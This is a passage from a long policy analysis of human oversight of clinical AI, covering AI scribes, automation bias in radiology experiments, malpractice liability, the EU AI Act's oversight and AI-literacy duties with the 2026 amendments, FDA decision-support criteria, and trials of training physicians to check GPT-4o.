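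AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, create a different problem with time. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (Preston, Habli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the draft may not exist until the consultation is over. The doctor then has to check it from memory, perhaps after seeing several similar patients. An invented statement may stand out, but an omission or a slight change of emphasis can look plausible. For example, a draft could record that doctor and patient agreed on a biopsy they had only discussed. The clerk who books the biopsy was not in the room and has no way to know. The paper adds that the promise of saving time puts pressure on doctors to check quickly.

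Checking notes can work well. *For the record*, a review of this technology, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a misheard word is often easier to spot than an omission. Checking also takes time. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, this adds up to an hour and a half, so a scribe saves time only if writing the notes used to take longer.

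The anthropologist Roanne van Voorst heard about the same pressures in roundtable discussions with 121 doctors and nurses who work with algorithms. *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (van Voorst, 2024) draws on these discussions, as part of a five-year project with fieldwork in hospitals in six countries. Managers and policymakers expect AI to speed up care, but clinicians often gain new tasks, such as filling in digital forms and checking false alarms. Van Voorst compares the clinicians to judges who were supposed to read each case file and reach their own conclusion before comparing it with an AI's. Under time pressure, the judges often followed the AI without reviewing the file separately.

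Learning about the software also takes time. A Dutch professor of cardiology told van Voorst that colleagues attend training "to check off the checkbox" while thinking about the next patient in the waiting room. Van Voorst doesn't count how many participants held each view, so the commentary doesn't show how common such problems are.

### Authority over an output and over the system

A clinician who is free to reject an output may still find it burdensome to do so. In the thyroid case, the endocrinologist has to justify an override in writing. If each justification takes three minutes, a doctor who overrides 20 outputs in a day spends an hour on paperwork that a doctor who accepts all 20 avoids. The written reasons help colleagues who treat the patient later, so a hospital would want to keep them. It could shorten the form, or also require a reason when a doctor accepts an output that leads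 to an invasive procedure.

Rank also affects whether doctors challenge AI. Uniklinikum Dresden's *SherlockMS and the Case of the Blind Watchdog*, a humorous retelling of the *Lancet* Viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues, imagines a junior doctor who suspects an error but would hardly dare to question software that the hospital board spent millions on. Such a doctor needs to know where to take the disagreement. *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and treatment of thyroid cancer* recommends that hospitals specify in advance how clinicians should resolve disagreements with AI, refer uncertain outputs to someone else, and document who is responsible for the decision.

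Overriding the thyroid software protects only one patient, so if it starts flagging every cyst after an update, someone has to be able to switch it off for all patients. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on the errors that clinicians and language models have in common, proposes that each site name people who can pause a tool and who must order a new audit after any major update or sign of danger. Pausing is harder when a hospital depends on the software, because staff must then do the work without it. The people with this authority also need a plan for running the clinic during the pause.

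Published accounts of clinical AI rarely describe such arrangements. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after launch. Yesil concludes that human oversight disappears when the software goes live. The review doesn't establish this, because researchers may have left such a mechanism out of their papers, and clinicians may still have been checking individual outputs.

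In a national sample of US hospitals, 58.1% monitored their AI after implementation in 2024, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. Most of these did not continuously check for drift, which is a gradual change in performance as patients, equipment or practice change. Monitoring by a data team also does not necessarily give a nurse who has noticed a run of bad alerts any say in whether the software stays on.

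### How the fear of blame affects review

Legal risk can influence a review even if nobody sues. In 2019, law academics at Michigan and Harvard pointed out that malpractice law protects doctors who follow standard care, as MedTech Dive reported at the time. A doctor who departs from standard care on an AI's advice may be liable if the patient is injured. Doctors are therefore legally safest using AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, but patients then lose the benefit of advice that is better than standard care. The academics expected this to change if AI became part of standard care.

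Doctors also have to consider what the record will show. AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) is an interview with Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at the Warren Alpert Medical School who studies how radiologists and jurors respond to AI. In an earlier experiment, Bernstein's group asked radiologists to read 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, and decide who needed a follow-up CT scan. The radiologists read the same X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart. In three sessions they also saw results they believed came from AI programs. The researchers had invented these results and made 12 of them wrong, labelling four cancer cases normal and eight cancer-free cases abnormal.

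The researchers said before one session that the AI results would stay in the patient's file, and before another that they would be deleted. In the final session, the results were to stay on file, and a box also marked the suspicious area. The table shows the radiologists' errors on the 12 X-rays with wrong AI results.

| | Cancers missed | Patients without cancer sent for a scan |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
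| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Most of the harm came from the wrong results themselves. Telling radiologists that the results would be deleted reduced both kinds of error by about six percentage points, but only the reduction in unnecessary scans was statistically significant. That reduction amounts to roughly two readings out of 40, since the analysis included five radiologists and eight such X-rays. Its direction is still plausible, because a radiologist who ignores a flag that later proves right leaves evidence for the patient's lawyer only if the hospital keeps the flag. The effect could be larger in a hospital, since nobody could sue the participants over a research X-ray.

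Bernstein's group has also studied how mock jurors judge a radiologist who misses a disease. Jurors were significantly more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the image only once, after seeing the AI's result, than if the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. Reading twice takes longer, and Bernstein told AJMC that each practice must decide whether the legal protection is worth the time. Making a judgement before seeing the AI's result may not make patients safer, though. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, doctors who committed to their own judgement first caught no more errors than the others.

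In other experiments by the group, people considered radiologists more liable for missing a disease if the radiologists had contradicted an AI than if they had worked without one. Telling people how often the AI was wrong made them more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with it. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise overestimate AI's accuracy. Published error rates could therefore help doctors in court as well as in the clinic.

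These findings leave a doctor with no safe choice when the AI recommends something other than standard care. The doctor risks liability for departing from standard care by following the advice, or harsher blame for rejecting it if the AI was right. Medical Economics reports that the management researcher Shefali Patil and co-authors call this position "no-win" and warn that it could increase burnout and medical errors.

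### Three critiques of the clinician in the loop

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that patients cannot rely on clinician review as a failsafe, an idea borrowed from engineering. Such a policy seems to offer safety while letting developers release new systems quickly, but it makes clinicians guarantors of products they did not design. It also assumes that they can reliably catch the errors of complex software while caring for patients. Clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention, and they must also judge whether each output suits the patient's clinical, cultural and moral circumstances.

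Toro-Tobon and colleagues also stress that different kinds of AI need different governance. Regulators often don't examine in-house risk scores or general-purpose chatbots, so under a uniform rule that a clinician must approve the output, doctors have the most to check when they use these tools. A reviewer who catches a third of errors, about the best result for any single error in Biro's experiment, still helps patients if the review spoils few correct outputs. But if a hospital has no other safeguard, the other two-thirds of errors will get through.

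Nicholson Price would prepare some medical AI to work without a clinician's constant supervision. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) describes governance at three levels: national bodies such as the FDA, the hospital, and the clinician in the room. Work that one level leaves undone falls to the next. Price cites an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. Testing at each new site could reveal such a fault, but small or poorly funded hospitals often lack the staff. The task then falls to clinicians, most of whom lack the time or expertise for it, as The Regulatory Review explains.

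Sometimes no suitable clinician is available. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price considers a tool that can do part of an ophthalmologist's job. It could bring eye care to places without an ophthalmologist, but not if an ophthalmologist has to check every result.

In the short term, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited roles. A hospital should decide whether it expects clinicians to explain results kindly to patients or to verify that the results are accurate. It should also provide training and monitor how well clinicians and AI perform together. In the long term, developers would test their systems with minimal help from clinicians, including in settings with little medical expertise. The FDA would require developers to evaluate how a system might be used, and after its release experts would audit random samples of its work.

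Random audits are better at finding common errors than rare ones. If software makes a dangerous error in one case in 1,000, an audit of 100 cases has about a 10% chance of including one. Auditors would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance, and they would still have to recognise the error. Price acknowledges in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed. Routine reporting does not cover problems such as worse performance in particular groups, and a health system that notices a problem has no obvious way to tell others. Removing the clinician would therefore be safe only after institutions had built much better monitoring than they have now.

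Abulibdeh and colleagues are more concerned with which patients are harmed. They argue that AI can spread existing inequities at unprecedented scale, and that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer is badly placed to detect harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Suppose software is wrong for 5% of patients in general but for 20% of older women from one ethnic minority, who make up 2% of a clinic's patients. A doctor who uses it for 1,000 patients a year will see about 20 of these women, and the software will be wrong for about four of them, instead of one at the general rate. The doctor is unlikely to notice a pattern in so few cases. A hospital with 100 such doctors would have about 400 errors in this group instead of 100, enough to reveal the problem if it compared the group's results with those of other patients.

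Because constraints at work keep clinicians from questioning outputs properly, Abulibdeh and colleagues also object that current governance blames individuals and hides the part that institutions play. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it. They make three proposals:

- **Co-reasoning.** Clinicians would treat AI as one voice in their deliberation.
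- **Community-owned governance.** Communities would have the authority to suspend a harmful system.
- **Institutional liability.** The law would move responsibility from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

Co-reasoning seems hard to reconcile with its proponents' own account of the problem, because deliberation takes time that clinicians don't have. Community governance would let people outside the hospital hierarchy stop a system, although they would also have to consider the patients it was helping. Institutional liability addresses time and authority most directly. A hospital that pays for errors has a reason to lengthen appointments and simplify the override form, both of which it controls. But it might instead forbid doctors to depart from the AI's recommendations, if its lawyers thought that policy easier to defend.

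The AMA also wants physicians, developers and healthcare organisations to share responsibility, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). But the AMA represents physicians, who would gain from sharing it, and its issue brief does not bind a court.

### What the clinician knows about the patient

Institutions can compare thousands of cases, but they don't meet the patient. In a Medical Protection essay (2025), the author accepts that humans may become the weak link as AI grows more reliable, but still considers the clinician essential. They argue that AI cannot fully understand a patient's values, preferences and context, and that doctors cannot delegate to an algorithm a conversation about uncertainty or consent.

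Some of this context is never entered into a computer. Clinicians told van Voorst that they often sense, and sometimes smell, that something is wrong with a patient. Nurses who visited patients at home had learned that unwashed hair or a pile of dishes left for days could mean someone needed more help. When remote care by camera replaced visits, they worried about missing these signs and began contacting patients in additional ways. An auditor who checked the software's outputs only against the health record would miss such signs.

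Clinicians also gather information by asking patients questions. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 portal conversations, in which drafts from six commercial models often skipped follow-up questions. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) adds that the drafts often missed clinical context. The researchers measured how closely the drafts matched what doctors would write, so a better draft could score badly for being different. Even so, a doctor who knows the patient can ask the missing question before replying, when it is too late to do so in a later audit.

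Local knowledge may be most needed where clinicians have the least time to apply it. Participants in *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* warned that models built on data from rich countries can give biased or irrelevant predictions unless local experts review them. But Abulibdeh and colleagues note that many clinicians in poorer countries have so many patients that constant review is unrealistic and may add risk. Local experts could still test a system before a clinic adopts it and rule out its use in patients for whom it works badly.

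The argument from context is also stronger for some clinicians than for others. The abstract of Price's article says only that the person in the loop "presumably knows the patient". An endocrinologist who has just examined the patient's thyroid does, but a radiologist reading a stranger's scan may have less information about the patient than software connected to the health record. Context also helps more with deciding what to do about an output than with checking it. A patient's dread of surgery is a good reason to discuss alternatives to a biopsy, but knowing about it doesn't help the doctor see a cancer that the software has missed. Context does sometimes help with checking, since a nurse who sees that a patient with a low sepsis score looks gravely ill has evidence that the score is wrong.

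Hospitals can use this knowledge without making each clinician the final safeguard. If several endocrinologists record that they rejected a flag because the nodule was a typical cyst, the hospital can detect a fault that each of them saw only once or twice. This requires a record of every disagreement, but the chest X-ray experiment suggests that doctors disagree less readily when the AI's result stays on file. A hospital can promise not to discipline anyone over these records, but legislators and courts decide whether a patient's lawyer can obtain them.

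## Why laws and professional bodies turn to training

Legislators can require a hospital to have a clinician review an AI system's output before it affects a patient, but this does not ensure that the clinician will recognise a bad output. Most rules on clinical AI therefore depend on clinicians being trained, whether the rules call for that training or presuppose it. The rules differ in whether anyone must check that the training worked and in how much they require of the software's maker.

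### What the EU AI Act asks of makers and hospitals

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include products that an outside body must assess for safety before sale, as EU device law requires for most software used in diagnosis. The thyroid software would therefore normally count as high-risk.

Article 14 applies to providers, the Act's word for those who develop a system or sell it under their own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the overseer to:

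- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

An engineer can build a stop button, but understanding, awareness and correct interpretation depend on the overseer, and a provider can only encourage them with a clear screen and a good manual. This is why a demand for oversight becomes a demand for training, although Article 14 mentions training only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and not for clinical systems. Two trained people must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control, whereas the Act doesn't require a second reviewer for a clinical finding such as a suspected cancer.

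Article 26 applies to hospitals as deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. Their central duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. The article defines none of these terms and leaves hospitals free to organise their own staff. Hospitals must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it endangers patients even when staff follow the instructions for use.

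*The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, concludes that Article 26 creates a de facto obligation to start training staff now, because clinicians cannot oversee or override a system without understanding its capabilities and limits. It cites an EU-commissioned study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. Breaking the rules on high-risk systems can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, so hospitals have good reason to prepare. But Article 26 also requires that the people overseeing a system have authority and support, which a course can't supply.

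Article 4 covers all kinds of AI, including general-purpose chatbots. It sets a duty on AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. The duty also covers contractors and others who use AI on an organisation's behalf.

### The 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July. Article 4 had required organisations to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. They must still take account of what their staff already know, and where and on whom the AI is used. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

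The legislators changed the duty because they concluded that a strict one did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*). Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, describes the new duty as closer to an obligation of means, which requires a hospital to make an effort, than to an obligation of result, which requires it to succeed. The change may be smaller in practice than on paper. A "sufficient level" of knowledge is hard to enforce if nobody measures it, and the European Commission had already advised in 2025 that Article 4 did not oblige anyone to measure what employees know.

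The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were not ready. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those that triage emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in medical devices and other regulated products. Article 4 has applied since February 2025, so the Act already requires a hospital to support its staff's AI literacy. It does not yet require the hospital to make sure that the person checking the thyroid software is competent to do so.

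If a system is on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply to it, they cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private clinic that installs the thyroid software in June 2028 might therefore never have to comply with Article 26 for that product. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. This deadline would cover many public hospitals if national law treats them as public authorities.

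Caroli reports that the European Parliament wanted to exempt regulated products, including toys and medical devices, from the high-risk rules, arguing that other laws already covered them. In the end, only machinery, one of twelve sectors, was exempted, so medical devices remain under the rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release records the final vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

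The compromise gave the Commission a new power to limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where device law already protects people at least as well, provided that overall protection doesn't fall. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the limits. The Commission could therefore relieve a manufacturer of part of its duty under Article 14 to design for oversight, but it could not use this power to relieve a hospital of its duty to assign trained people, because that duty is in Article 26. Patients would lose nothing if device law did demand equally good design. According to Mondaq, a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 goes further and would make the device regulations the main regime for medical AI.

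### Guidance from the FDA, the WHO and professional bodies

US federal law takes a different approach to decision-support software. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, such software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or guidelines.
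3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to them.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The thyroid software fails the first criterion, so it remains a device no matter how well the endocrinologist understands it. A program that suggests an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and recent hospital stays might not be a device.

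None of the criteria mentions training, but the fourth assumes that a clinician can judge the basis for a recommendation once the software displays it. According to the CITI Program, which runs courses for researchers, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling explain in plain language, among other things, the intended users and patients, the data behind the algorithm, the results of clinical validation and the known limitations. A clinician can use much of this information even if the model is opaque, but only if they know, for example, why a test set with a high proportion of cancers makes a flag look more trustworthy than it is.

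The FDA doesn't extend this assumption to clinicians who have no time to review. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions generally fails the fourth criterion. According to the National Law Review, the agency also considers how automated the software is. In one example from the guidance, a program estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, and the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules on it. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it stays under FDA oversight. Here the FDA addresses a weakness in human review by regulating the product instead of educating the user.

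The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards that license US doctors. Its April 2024 policy, quoted in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. The FSMB accepts that a physician may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but still expects the physician to interpret the output and justify the decision. The physician is accountable under the policy whether or not anyone has taught them about the system.

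Guidance for hospitals is more explicit about training. The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) brings together health systems, technology companies and patient groups. Their 2025 guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, warns that AI may develop faster than hospitals can train their staff, and recommends continuing education to "bridge the knowledge gap". Training is one of its seven elements, alongside governance, monitoring and the reporting of safety events. According to Digital Health Insights, the guidance recommends general AI literacy training, on how AI works and where it fails, as well as training for particular uses. Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* notes that the recommendations have no regulatory force. The Joint Commission has since introduced a voluntary certification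 for hospitals that covers training. 24x7 Magazine reports that it does not certify any AI product.

The World Health Organization's guidance is not binding either. *Beyond Automation* summarises the WHO's principles as human autonomy, safety, transparency and accountability. Under accountability, the WHO asks those responsible for AI to make sure that appropriately trained people use it.

| Rule or guidance | Legal force | Training of clinicians |
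|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Binding now | Required as an effort to support AI literacy, with no set level |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding on device makers from August 2028 | Assumed: the design must enable overseers to understand the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Binding on hospitals that use AI devices from August 2028 | Required: overseers must have the necessary training and competence |
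| FDA guidance on decision support | The four criteria are law, but the guidance is not binding | Assumed: clinicians can judge the basis for a recommendation |
| FSMB policy | A model for state boards, not itself law | Assumed in its rule on accountability |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Voluntary | Advised, and part of a voluntary certification |
| WHO guidance | Not binding | Advised |

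### Teaching the limits of an opaque system

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. No statute can change that for an existing neural network, but its users can learn where it goes wrong, for example that the thyroid software often flags harmless cysts. This is probably the best argument for training, and it fits well with Article 14, which requires overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations, not its inner workings.

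Nobody can teach these limits, though, until someone has measured them. If the developer never tested the software separately on cysts, a teacher can say only that cysts might be a problem. Useful training depends on what the developer knows and discloses. The 2026 amendments help a little: when a company or hospital turns another provider's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now pass on the system's known limitations and failure modes. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could put that in its terms of use, and a hospital that adapted the chatbot for diagnosis anyway would have to find the failures itself.

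A doctor who knows when to be suspicious must still check the answer. Ashoo describes three steps for checking a language model's answer. The doctor confirms first that the cited sources exist and contain what the answer cites them for, then that the answer interprets them correctly, and finally that the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits this patient. A short course could teach any doctor to look up a citation, but judging whether the answer fails to account for a study's exclusion criteria takes knowledge of the field and time to read. A doctor who completes all three steps has done much of the work that the AI was supposed to save.

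### Competence as a condition of fair blame

It is unfair to blame people for failing at a task nobody prepared them for. If medical boards hold physicians accountable for harm from systems the physicians cannot explain, someone owes those physicians training in those systems. Training would also help meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, since the endocrinologist who already accepts responsibility for the biopsy would learn what the software gets wrong.

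This is a good reason not to blame untrained doctors, but legislators could act on it just as well by making the hospital or the developer pay for errors instead, as Abulibdeh and colleagues propose. A course also doesn't make blame fair if the doctor still can't do the task afterwards. Ashoo cites a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information generated by GPT-4o, by then an old model. A course that raised that figure to 25% would be worth having, but a doctor who missed an error would still have done what most trained colleagues do.

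Training could even leave doctors more exposed to liability. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, guidance from Germany's network regulator, warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed. It advises organisations to keep records so they can prove what they did. Those records protect the hospital, but if the thyroid course covered false flags on cysts, a lawyer could use the attendance list against an endocrinologist who later accepted such a flag.

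### The precedent of medical licensing

States already protect patients by controlling who may practise medicine. They rely on years of education, supervised practice and examinations rather than on checking each step of a surgeon's work, and professional bodies can present AI training as an extension of this system.

The comparison supports a stricter duty than most of these rules impose. Medical students have to pass examinations, not just attend lectures, but Article 4 only requires that clinicians receive support. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the article does not require standardised courses or external certificates. Article 26 comes closer to licensing because it requires competence as well as training, but it does not require an examination.

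Knowledge of AI also goes out of date faster than knowledge of anatomy. A software update can change which nodules the program flags, and what the endocrinologist learned last year may then be wrong. *Beyond Automation* warns that medical education built around one generation of tools may be obsolete before it begins. It recommends focusing on more durable abilities, such as judging what is true enough to act on and what matters to this patient. Those abilities are valuable, but clinicians also need to know how often the current version of the software is wrong about cysts. They need tool-specific training, which covers one system's intended use, measured accuracy and known failures, and they need it again after each important update.

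Medicine has never relied on education alone. Doctors learn pharmacology, but a regulator assesses the evidence for a drug before they may routinely prescribe it. Lunde's search suggests that the equivalent evidence is missing for most AI devices, so clinicians' education has to compensate for more than it does with drugs.

### Cost and the appeal of a paper trail

Training takes much less staff time than giving clinicians longer to review each case. If a department of 30 radiologists took a 20-hour course in AI literacy, the length of the training physicians received in one trial that Ashoo describes, it would use 600 working hours. If the same department reads 200,000 images a year, one extra minute per image would use about 3,300 hours a year. Even if the radiologists repeated the whole course annually, it would take less than a fifth of that time. Whether training is the better use of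 time depends on how many more errors they catch, and in that trial the trained physicians still showed substantial automation bias.

Training is also easy to document. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends recording the type, content and length of each training measure and the participants' names. A hospital can collect this in an afternoon. Measuring how often clinicians catch the AI's errors is much harder. Regulators may want to see these records even if they never enforce the literacy duty by itself. The law firm Travers Smith thinks they are more likely to treat missing training as an aggravating factor when an organisation has broken another part of the Act, so the records are useful to a hospital's lawyers even if the training was ineffective.

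Critics can reasonably suspect that institutions favour training because it is easy to inspect, but the documents don't prove it. The EU's recitals justify literacy by people's need for the skills to make informed decisions, and don't mention ease of inspection. Being easy to inspect is in any case an advantage, since hospitals can safely ignore a duty that no one can check. The harm comes when inspectors check only attendance. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends regularly evaluating whether training has met its objectives, and a hospital could do that by testing clinicians on cases where it knows the AI is wrong.

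### From the maker to the user

Another objection is that training makes users compensate for faults that the developer could remove. Suppose the thyroid software flags cysts because its training data contained too few of them. The developer could correct the fault once by adding more cysts to the data. If instead 500 hospitals each teach ten endocrinologists about it for an hour, the lessons take 5,000 hours of doctors' time. Some of the doctors will forget what they learned, and every new doctor will need the same lesson.

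Guidance for hospitals can't do much about this. The Joint Commission and CHAI say their document is not intended to direct the development of AI tools. That limit is sensible for a body that accredits hospitals, but it means a hospital could earn the certificate while using poor software.

The objection works less well against the EU AI Act, which gives providers the duty of design before it places any duties on hospitals. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act puts too much of the responsibility on providers. It requires them to enable awareness of automation bias, but this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also think a requirement of awareness would be difficult to enforce. A provider might try to satisfy it with a warning in the manual, but whether an endocrinologist remembers that warning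 at the end of a long clinic depends partly on how many patients the hospital has booked. The provider doesn't control that, and an inspector can't see it by examining the product.

Confidence in trained reviewers may also reduce the pressure on AI makers. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a critic complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once a person oversees it. Certifying reviewers could make that mistake more tempting.

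Some of the burden does belong with users, because a developer can't foresee every scanner, patient group and local habit, and redesign can't remove every error. For example, the endocrinologists at one hospital may be the only people who can learn that the software performs badly with their older ultrasound machine. The objection is sound where a hospital or regulator accepts training in place of a repair the maker could have made.

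### A duty to train and a duty to oversee well

Suppose a hospital gives all its endocrinologists a one-hour course on the thyroid software and files the attendance list. One of them learns nothing and later accepts an incorrect flag that a competent reviewer would have rejected. The hospital has probably complied with Article 4, because it took measures and did not have to guarantee anyone's level of AI literacy. Once Article 26 applies, the hospital may breach it by assigning oversight to someone without the necessary competence.

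Now suppose that the endocrinologist learned everything in training but has only one minute for each scan, so the oversight still fails. A regulator would have to argue that the hospital had not provided the "necessary support", and it is unclear from the Act whether that includes time. If the doctor has competence, training, authority and support but still misses most errors, the hospital seems to have met its duty to assign suitable people, because that duty doesn't depend on how many errors they catch. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", but this is a requirement on the provider's design. None of these articles requires a hospital to show that its reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

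Legislators would find it hard to impose such a duty on individuals. If a doctor catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. A hospital could not guarantee much from that result, which is a fair defence of the new wording of Article 4. Giving the same test to 30 doctors would produce 600 results and a much more precise estimate for the department. A law could require that estimate without requiring anyone to guarantee an individual doctor's performance. It would also have to require the false override rate, so that no department could pass by rejecting outputs indiscriminately.

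## What oversight training teaches, and what trials found

Hospitals and regulators expect training to protect patients by teaching clinicians how a system fails. That knowledge is meant to help clinicians judge more accurately when to trust the system, so that they look more closely at the outputs most likely to be wrong and override the ones that are. If any of these steps fails, patients are no safer, even if every clinician passes a quiz on the course.

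### From a lesson to a correct override

An endocrinologist may learn on a course that the thyroid software often flags harmless cysts. For the lesson to help, it has to be true of the version now running in the clinic, which an update may have changed, and the endocrinologist has to apply it to the next cyst. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, lists accurate expectations of a system among the possible remedies for automation bias. But people can judge a system's accuracy well and still follow its mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked participants to estimate how often an AI's recommendations had been wrong. The group given no information about its accuracy came closest, with an average estimate of 22% against a true rate of 17%, but had made more errors than any other group on the cases where the AI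 was wrong.

Closer checking also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A course might give doctors a more realistic view of AI, but correcting its mistakes would still take a busy doctor extra work.

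A second look helps only clinicians who know enough to recognize the error. In Hedman and colleagues' eardrum experiment, participants usually misdiagnosed the misleading images even without the false advice. They needed to know more about ears, which a lesson about AI would not have taught them. A course that only makes doctors more suspicious will also make them override correct advice more often.

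### What a course contains

The most general kind of course is AI literacy training. Physicians in two Pakistani trials took 20 hours of it, learning what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) propose teaching clinicians, for example, that a language model predicts the next piece of text and is not an all-knowing oracle. They add that medicine has no agreed minimum for what clinicians who work with AI should know about the technology. A general course may not cover topics specific to a clinician's specialty, such as cysts for an endocrinologist.

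Tool-specific training would fill that gap. An hour on the thyroid software might cover which patients it is for, its error rates for cysts and solid nodules, a dozen images it has wrongly flagged, and how to reject a flag and report a suspected fault. Ong and colleagues describe something similar in aviation, where an automatic landing system comes with a maximum crosswind above which pilots are not allowed to use it. Makers of language models can't yet offer such clear limits, so a teacher can explain less about a chatbot than about an image classifier tested on each type of nodule.

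In error-exposure training, clinicians practice on cases in which the AI is deliberately wrong, and they get feedback. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in sepsis care, suggests four exercises that a teacher could combine in one session. The clinician assesses the patient before seeing the AI's advice, then checks systematically whether anything in the examination or test results contradicts it. If something does, the clinician takes a "diagnostic time-out" to think again. Some of the advice is deliberately wrong, such as a low sepsis score for a patient with a racing heart and falling blood pressure, and the teacher then reveals which scores were wrong. Many of the scores should be right, because a trainee who sees only errors will learn to reject all the AI's advice.

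The first of these exercises teaches clinical reasoning as much as it teaches oversight. Ong and colleagues suggest that medical schools and hospitals should perhaps keep AI tools from trainees until the trainees reach basic competence without them.

### Two trials of trained physicians

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) and colleagues ran two randomised trials of GPT-4o with physicians who had taken the 20-hour course. The first, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (*Nature Health*, 2026), randomly assigned 60 licensed physicians to use conventional resources either alone or with GPT-4o. Each had 75 minutes for up to six written cases, and 58 physicians finished the study.

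The score measured reasoning as well as the final answer. According to the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), physicians earned points for naming three possible diagnoses, listing the findings for and against each, choosing the most likely one and proposing up to three next steps.

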